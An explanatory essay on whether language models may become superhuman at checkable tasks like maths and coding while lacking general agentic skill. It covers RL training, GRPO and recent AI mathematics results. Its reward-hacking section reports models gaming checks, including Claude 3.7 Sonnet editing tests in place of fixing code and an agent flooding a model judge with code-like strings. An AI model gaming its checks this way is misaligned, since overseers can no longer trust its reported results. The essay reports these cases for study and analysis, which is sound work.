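# Could language models become superhuman without learning to act as general agents?

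## What is being assumed?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train them further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. One common forecast is that over the next few years these models will keep improving much as they do now, through greater scale and more training on particular kinds of task, without learning to handle unfamiliar situations. Continued far enough, this kind of progress would lead to a system that proves theorems and rewrites large programs better than any person, but that nobody could sensibly trust to start a small business.

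In this forecast, the narrow-improvement scenario, the models may well become superhuman, meaning that they beat the best human experts at a stated task on a stated measure. Merely doing the task faster or for less money doesn't count. But the models lack general agentic skill, which is the ability to enter an unfamiliar situation, work out how it behaves, form an unrehearsed plan, and correct it over a long stretch of work.

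Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has already had an AI agent run a small business. (An agent here is a language model that takes actions as well as writing replies.) The company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave the agent, named Luna, $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It also wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and let one worker arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts before the company told it to search its records for the rule. By August 2026 the shop had made sales but no profit. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* adds that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff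 and forced it to close.

The same company opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent using Google's Gemini, which went wrong in a similar way. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the agent competently arranged electricity, job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating, then bought 6,000 napkins and a supply of canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

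The firm's oldest venture suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, coming close to success but failing in curious ways. A year later, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he did not think humans could do much better. He was judging his own product, and a vending machine is among the most repetitive businesses. Still, the range of things an agent can run has grown within a year, and Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model than Anthropic's best by August.

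### How the models get their skills

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next fragment of text from books, websites and program code. A procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve these predictions. Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge and fluent prose, but it does not directly reward the model for getting things done.

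In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. When a program or an answer key decides the score, as with an equation or software that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called RLVR the new major stage of training in 2025. Karpathy observed that models trained this way learn, without anyone showing them, to break a problem into intermediate steps and go back and forth over it.

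To train this way, a laboratory needs RL environments, each with a task, a simulated workspace in which to attempt it, and a way to score the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a software project with one feature missing, which can be copied a thousand times so that a thousand agents can try to write the feature in parallel. He calls such tasks grindable, meaning that a laboratory can reset them and run thousands of attempts side by side. Ordering goods from a website is easy to check but harder to grind, because a live shop will detect and block a thousand automated customers. Building a company is harder still to grind, because the attempt happens in the real world, the result may take years, and nobody can replay those years a thousand times to find out which decision worked.

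A model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores notes, and sometimes divides a job among several copies of the model. Luna's scaffold connected it to security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. Two products that use the same model can therefore differ a lot in what they get done.

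"Scale" can mean three things, and forecasts often switch between them. A laboratory can pretrain larger models on more text, do more RL with more environments and rollouts, or let the finished model reason longer before it answers. Willison (2025), in *2025*, says OpenAI started the push for both RLVR and longer reasoning with its o1 model of September 2024. He uses the names for them interchangeably, but only RLVR changes the model's weights. Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, credit the major gains of late 2025 to growing RL computation, with pretraining still improving in the background. Scaling RL directs training toward particular tasks, because someone has to choose what the environments contain.

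### What general agentic skill consists of

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and AI systems find hard, has tried to divide the skill into parts that a test can measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the new demands of the foundation's next test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on that test, listed exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The test consists of turn-based games that are new to the player, who is given no instructions or objective.

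Exploring means acting to find something out, such as pressing a key in an unknown game to see what moves. Modelling means turning those observations into an account of the situation that predicts what the next action will do. A tester can check the account by asking for the prediction. An agent must also choose subgoals, either because nobody has stated the aim, as in ARC-AGI-3, or because the stated aim is too distant to act on. Luna, for example, was given the aim of making a profit and had to find every step towards it.

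Neither of the foundation's lists has a separate entry for noticing errors, though long tasks depend on it. A tester could change the rules of a task halfway through and count how many moves the agent keeps making under the old plan. Something similar happened by accident in the San Francisco shop, where Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months while the lateness continued. It recommended dismissal only after the company prompted it.

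For each level that an agent completes, ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. Credit is inversely proportional to the square of the number of actions, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, its credit varies as (*h*/*a*)², so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit it would earn by matching it. Restarting a level also counts as an action, whereas RL training depends on easy restarts. Computation between moves does not affect the score.

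*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* also argues that results on these games depend more on perception than on planning. If so, a model may score low because it misreads the screen, and an overall score cannot show which part of the skill is missing.

A model can also learn during a task. In-context learning uses what the model has read and done in the current session, without changing its weights. Continual learning would change the weights so that the lesson lasts, but Dwarkesh Patel notes that companies have so far managed this only for narrow purposes, such as predicting which edits a programmer will accept. Memory within a session takes a lot of storage. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B stores some 35 million times as much information for each fragment of text in a session as it kept for each fragment of its training text. This limits the context window, the stretch of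 text a model can work with at once. Landymore reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed that limit for the café's odd purchases, because the agent had no record of old orders once they dropped out of the window.

A system can use tools or work for a long time without having general agentic skill. A coding agent can run for hours and issue hundreds of commands while doing only familiar work, if someone has stated the goal, its training included many similar projects, and a test suite reports each mistake. A person who works out in ten minutes how to win an unfamiliar board game shows general agentic skill without using any tools. Chess shows even more clearly that a long task need not require general skill, since a serious game takes people hours and programs have beaten the best players for decades. Researchers often report a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can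 complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. A long time horizon is evidence of general agentic skill only to the extent that the tasks were unfamiliar to the model.

### What the scenario claims

The scenario assumes that current trends continue for a few years and that they do not produce general agentic skill. Either assumption could fail without the other. If money or computing power ran short, progress in mathematics and programming would stall too, and the scenario would not happen. If training in enough different environments produces a general agent, as the laboratories hope, the trends would continue but the models would also gain the missing skill.

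Language models' gains are already larger and easier to measure in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than in writing or consulting, according to The Decoder's April 2026 discussion of Karpathy's views. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the industry has narrowed its aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research. These observations don't show whether general skill comes as a by-product.

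People doubt to very different degrees that language models will acquire general agentic skill. The strongest view is that they never will. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, speaks for a school of thought which holds that language models may keep improving at some things but "will definitely always be bad at other things", and that transforming the world would require those other things. Some members have a theory of what such AI requires and think language models are not built the right way. Others extrapolate from the weaknesses of current models and expect data or computing power to run out before language models get that far. Byrnes's own reasons are mainly theoretical, and he declines to publish them in full for fear of hastening dangerous AI. His position is consistent, but it gives readers little to test.

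"This route" also needs defining. A commenter under Byrnes's post separated three claims that people often merge: that scaling up the present design will fail, that the same kind of network will fail if it learns only by predicting text, and that the network design is itself the obstacle. The narrow-improvement scenario includes RL and extra computation when the model is used, so an argument against text prediction alone does not apply to it.

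A more modest version is that the skill will not come within a few years. Byrnes allows for something close to this in a footnote, where progress need only slow enough for another kind of AI to get there first. Dwarkesh Patel gives a reason to expect delay. He puts models at about a millionth of people's sample efficiency during training, meaning that they improve far less per example. Skills that a laboratory cannot train through mass repetition should therefore come slowly. He does not conclude that the wait will be long, however, and sketches how models might be learning on the job by the end of 2027.

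The mildest version of the assumption is that general agentic skill comes later than the other skills. The survey *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026) ranks reliability as the biggest obstacle and also the one with the clearest improvement, and says it is easy to imagine someone overcoming the remaining limits. Models' skill at operating ordinary websites and applications has already lagged behind their coding. Dwarkesh Patel expects it to improve rapidly once AI systems can build faithful copies of those applications to practise on.

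The scenario depends on the claim about the next few years. "Later than the other skills" is too weak, since the lag might be only eight months. "Never by this route" is stronger than necessary and still does not guarantee the scenario, because another method could supply the skill. Byrnes himself thinks ten or twenty years is ample time for techniques that do not yet exist to appear and mature.

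None of these versions requires progress to stop. Byrnes used the word "plateau" in 2023, but in June 2026 he added a note regretting it and gave chess engines as an example. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), yet nobody expects the series to take over the world. Such progress looks like a plateau only when it is averaged with skills that aren't improving. On a test of half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, the engine would stay at 50% however strong its chess became. So a rising mathematics score is not evidence against the narrow-improvement scenario, and a flat score on a mixed test does not prove that progress has ended.

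The comparison with Stockfish shows that the scenario is coherent, but it is much weaker evidence that the scenario is likely. Stockfish's programmers built it for chess, and it has no way to attempt even a trivia question. A language model can attempt almost any task that fits into text, and RL trains a single set of weights on many tasks at once. Unlike in a chess engine, improvement in one domain can therefore carry over to others.

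## How can training on narrow tasks take a model past human level?

Pretraining is a kind of imitation. A model trained to predict moves in games between average chess players does best by predicting the moves such players would make, so a brilliant move they would miss counts as an error. This limit isn't strict, because a model can combine knowledge from many people, but imitation does pull a model towards the level of its examples. Training can instead use a scoring rule, which doesn't need examples to imitate. If an attempt wins the game or passes the tests, training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not any person would have thought of it.

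The best-known example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Its successor AlphaZero learned without human games, using only the rules and the results of its own games, and beat the strongest programs at Go, chess and shogi. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites such successes as the source of the hope that RLVR would let language models improve themselves.

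Unlike most tasks, however, board games reward some attempts even when the player is a beginner. One side usually wins a game of Go even if both play badly, so AlphaZero could learn from its first game. A language model that writes random symbols will almost never prove a theorem. It has to start out good enough to succeed occasionally, which is why RL on language models depends so heavily on pretraining.

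### One update, step by step

The best-documented method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in its DeepSeekMath work, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and later used it to train its R1 model. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Dylan Patel and AJ expect the large laboratories to prefer private variants of PPO, an older method, but the basic cycle is the same.

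Suppose the model receives one mathematics problem and writes eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training procedure then computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. For each attempt, the procedure works out which small change to the weights would make that text more likely and multiplies the change by the advantage. Adding the results together gives an update that makes the model more likely to write the two correct solutions and less likely to write the six wrong ones.

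| Successes in eight attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

When only one attempt succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation strongly reinforces it. Training reinforces every part of the attempt equally, including any pointless detour in a correct solution. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures. This is one reason the method needs so many rollouts.

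The model learns nothing from a group with no successes. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a success (1 − 0.999⁸). If it solves the problem once in ten tries, 57% will. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which the model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

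In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models on a graph-searching task that the starting model never solved. The models did not start learning when the researchers tried denser rewards, incentives for variety or finer credit assignment. They did learn once easier versions of the task were added, without any change to the algorithm.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), partial credit helped only as a warm-up. Rewarding the model for each test its programs passed stopped helping after about 100 training steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs were fully correct. The researchers then rewarded only full success, and the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps before it suddenly found the key strategy. So a model can sometimes learn a task at which it initially never succeeds, provided someone can build up to it from tasks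 the model can already do.

### Which tasks can a laboratory train this way?

Training a model past human level on a narrow task first requires a reliable way to check its results. The laboratory must also be able to run the task thousands of times from the same starting point, get the result quickly, and begin with a model that sometimes succeeds. None of these requirements depends on how well humans perform the task. For example, a program that checks proofs can accept a valid proof even if no mathematician has found it before. Training can therefore continue past the level of the best human as long as the check remains sound and the model keeps finding better solutions.

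Computer use, which means operating ordinary websites and applications, shows that being able to check results is not enough. A program can check the result as easily as in coding, but Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that computer use has lagged mainly because live websites make it harder to practice repeatedly. Patel and AJ add that agents on real sites sporadically run into puzzles and scripts designed to keep out bots. An attempt can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with how well the agent chose its actions.

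Dwarkesh Patel offers other causes that the comparison doesn't rule out. Models see much less good visual material than text in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about as much of the context window as a million tokens of text. But he expects rapid improvement from faithful copies of applications, and that would be a good test of his explanation if the supply of visual training data stayed the same.

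There is no such copy of a court case or an election, just as there is none for building a company. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because the group mean equals that attempt's reward and the advantage is therefore zero whether the candidate wins or loses. Other RL methods can learn from a single attempt by comparing it with a predicted result, but they still need a great many attempts before their predictions are any good.

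Slow feedback also reduces how much training a laboratory can do. In a day, it can run 1,440 rounds of a one-minute task one after another, but only one round of a day-long task. Running more copies in parallel gives each update more evidence, but it does not shorten the time between updates.

Because a model must sometimes succeed in order to learn, its training problems have to be chosen carefully. Patel and AJ report that Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of training its Qwen-3 model. Finding even this many took a lot of filtering and computation, because each question had to be as hard as possible while staying within the model's range. A problem set that suits one model will be too easy for its successor.

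When no program can check the answer, a laboratory can have another language model grade each attempt against written criteria. OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write such criteria for health questions. Grading this way extends RL to medicine, writing and strategy, but it partly restores the limit on imitation, because a grader trained on human examples of good work may not recognise work that is better than all of them.

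### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it gained in pretraining. This matters for the narrow-improvement scenario because, if RL can only draw on abilities a model already has, more of it will not produce general agentic skill unless that skill is present in some form after pretraining.

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a large *k*, the measure therefore includes problems that the model can solve but usually doesn't.

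They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on one set of mathematics problems, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems before RL than after it. In a separate training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

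A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, so the researchers also read solutions by hand. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 out of 25 grade-school problems that it rarely solved. Distillation, which trains a model on written solutions from a stronger model, did raise performance at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RLVR of the time did not take models beyond what their base models could already do, but left open whether much more RL would change the result.

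By contrast, ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, presented evidence that prolonged RL can uncover behaviour the starting model does not show even under extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). Any such claim is hard to establish, because behaviour that never appeared in the samples may still have been possible but very rare.

Both results could be right. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that one success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 12.5%. At that rate, pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost 100%. Most RLVR updates go to problems with at least one success, where they cannot raise pass@256 but do make the model's solutions less varied. The researchers tracked the problems that a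 7-billion-parameter model had failed on all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell.

They then restricted training to problems with no success among the eight attempts. This requires a variant of the update that gives failures a negative reward without comparing them with the group, so that the model at least learns to avoid the wrong solutions it just tried. On difficult tests, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level. The experiment is good evidence that the narrowing comes partly from how laboratories allocate updates across problems. It is weaker evidence of new ability, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256 attempts. Chen and colleagues add an analysis of this sampling noise, but they only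 test models with up to 7 billion parameters.

Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by giving models a few worked solutions to problems at or beyond the limit of their ability, then continuing with RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. But the solutions came from a teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation at least as well as it fits the claim that RL discovers things by itself.

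At the largest scale, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to a pretrained model with a trillion parameters in *Ring-Zero*. They report an early discovery phase, in which the model became able to solve a wider range of problems, followed by a long phase of sharpening within that range. But they describe the first phase as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is close to the opposing view that RL draws out abilities the pretrained model already has.

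*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for agents, even though pretraining text contains few examples of a program calling tools over many turns. The study compared 14 pairs of models on three tests of tool use, giving the base models a light scaffold. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a base model with 31 billion parameters completed more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the version with further training. The further training did make the model more reliable on some tasks, raising the share it always completed from 0% to 26%. The comparison is limited because the companies haven't fully disclosed how they trained the models, and the researchers switched off the trained models' extended reasoning. Shopping in a simulator is also much simpler than running a real shop.

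Not every study finds a loss of range. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 stages of training on grade-school arithmetic. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of about three problems in a sample of 128. They also trained simple detectors to find signs of arithmetic errors in the model's internal activity, and these worked about equally well at every stage. They take this as evidence that RLVR changed which answers the model gave without changing how it represented mistakes. However, the model could already solve nearly all the problems within 256 attempts, so the study was poorly suited to detecting new abilities.

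Experiments with artificial tasks suggest that what RL can add depends on what the model can already do. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to separate two skills, recalling facts stored in the weights and using new facts supplied in the prompt. Models that learned the combined task from examples reached 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but only 18% on new ones. RL closed much of the gap, but only when the model had first mastered each skill. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues more generally that the dispute has no single answer, because the result depends on whether the base model can already produce whole solutions, only their parts, or neither. RL makes whole solutions more likely and may be able to join parts together, but any missing parts have to come from another source.

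A model may be able to reach superhuman performance on a particular task just by combining kinds of steps it already knows. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a fifty-step argument about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Practice on short problems can therefore enable a model to solve long ones, perhaps including some that no person has solved, even if it never learns a new kind of step.

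This gives less reason to expect general agentic skill. But if the base model can already explore, model, choose subgoals and notice errors separately, RL could combine these abilities into general agentic skill. Testing whether such combinations carry over to domains outside the training requires experiments on transfer.

### When a high score does not mean skill

The training procedure has no access to what its designers wanted except through the score, so an attempt that exploits a loophole in the scoring rule gets the same positive advantage as an honest success. Researchers call this reward hacking. Patel and AJ recount an early case in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The rule measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block upside down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a program instead of fixing the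 program. Anthropic reported much less of this in Claude 4 after improving its training environments and monitoring.

Using a language model as the judge gives the model being trained more ways to get bad answers accepted. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent being trained to search for information learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its answers. These overwhelmed the judge, which then passed work that should have failed. Adding a check on style stopped this particular trick.

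A better judge reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared training with a weak judge, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and a stronger one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weak judge, the judge's scores on medical and scientific questions rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. With the stronger judge, both scores rose together, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the points the judge newly credited in medicine and 19–28% in science.

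The damage from a faulty checker is hard to measure because the true quality of an answer is usually unknown during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using tasks governed by written policies that a program can check exactly. It then tests the effect of damaging the checker in seven ways. Training on one of the faulty checkers gave a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every repeat of the experiment. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's score rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of the checker reversed the decline.

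A milder version affects ordinary mathematics tests. Many checkers look for the final answer in a particular place. Chen and colleagues found that relaxing this requirement raised the untrained model's scores on every test they used, so they attribute part of the gain from short RLVR runs to the model learning how to present its answers.

Loopholes do the most harm on the hardest tasks, where honest success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem properly once in 1,000 attempts and fools the checker once in 100. About ten out of every eleven rewarded attempts will then be false successes, and each update will mostly teach the model to cheat. A group of eight attempts with no honest solution would normally teach the model nothing, but if one of them fools the checker, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65.

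## Where are models already at or beyond expert level?

False successes are easiest to rule out in mathematics. A proof can be written in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every logical step. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the proof sounds or whether anybody understands it. But the kernel only confirms that the code proves the statement it contains, so a person still has to check that this statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve.

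### Mathematics

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of hard problems with known answers. On Tier 4, its hardest level, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. The corrections can't explain most of such a large gain. But experts wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can surpass those experts. OpenAI also paid for the original FrontierMath and had access to almost all its questions. Unsolved problems are a better test because their answers can't have leaked.

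The first big claim that a language model had solved open math problems was wrong. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of those posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first fairly famous problem resolved by a language model.

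OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, with a Lean proof for each result. The company said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. Experts who read the papers told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

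On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results that OpenAI judged significant. The average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems, but the model's success rate may differ because a group may answer several problems and OpenAI left out lesser results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that the company should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

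By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers to check them. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he does not claim to understand any. Within a day of the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

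Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more impressed. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects mathematicians who understood the new ideas to do a great deal with them.

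Even a valid Lean proof may not support the claims in the paper published with it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17.

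A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the accusation is true, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do without help.

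For its next Millennium problem, OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The other half of the problem, called the mass gap, remains open. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to check the result. In November they confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains.

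### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable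 to accept a false proof, which addresses the worry that the code might exploit a flaw in Lean itself.

Anthropic staff and Claude later rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted this version too. The Clay Institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, and the institute's rules for recognising a proof require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

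Claude and an expert, Alpöge, produced the proof together. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me", but he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge admits he has not mastered. Nobody has shown that Claude could have found the proof without him or with a less able partner.

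A person working without AI may also have proved the hypothesis. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it. If the draft is correct, at least one person could do without AI what Claude and Alpöge did together, although almost everyone else had failed for 167 years. The speed of progress would still be remarkable, because Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come by 2050.

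De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight they can share, which this one has not yet done. The Lean proof establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but their objection has force if the task is to explain why. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, still an unfinished draft, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

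The October manuscripts show the same gap between proving and explaining. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Models now prove theorems that experts could not, but often write them up worse than an expert would. We would expect this if skill grows fastest where a program can check the result, since no program checks whether a reader has understood.

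### Software

A program can also check software, but less thoroughly. Tests show whether the software behaves correctly in the cases they cover, but they reveal little about whether another programmer could maintain it.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt considered large programming projects that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the public models of March 2026 could complete such projects half the time if they would take a person between a month and several years, given a budget roughly equal to the cost of the human work. This time horizon is about 20 times as long as the one on tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four. He thinks the horizon is much shorter if the model has to succeed 90% of the time.

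Greenblatt based the estimate partly on his own trials. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, then gave agents two projects that he thought would take one person 3 to 30 years. The agents did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, they came close to beating a commercial-scale piece of closed-source software in some respects, but their version had bugs and missing features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Code quality was low in both. Greenblatt does not name the projects, so outsiders can't check his judgement.

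The agents got this far by writing tests and then working to pass them. If an agent makes a bad change, a test fails and the agent can try something else, so its mistakes waste time but seldom ruin the project. Without tests, it might build on the same mistake for days. Greenblatt had to remind his agents of their priorities and push them to continue when they stopped too early, but they could recover from poor choices by working longer.

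When a result can be checked, the laboratory can use the check in training and the agent can use it while working. Greenblatt thinks the second use matters more. He sees a much larger gap in performance between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only the laboratory can check than between tasks only the laboratory can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, training with reliable checks will not be enough for a model to do as well on tasks it cannot check itself as on tasks it can.

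Another explanation is that these projects are easy to divide. A company with an unlimited supply of programmers could rewrite an existing program even if each programmer worked for only a few days before someone else took over. Each would pick a failing test, see how the old program behaved, fix the fault and check that nothing else had broken. The result would probably be messy, like the agents' code. On this view, a project that takes a year may require an agent to do only a few days of connected work at a time.

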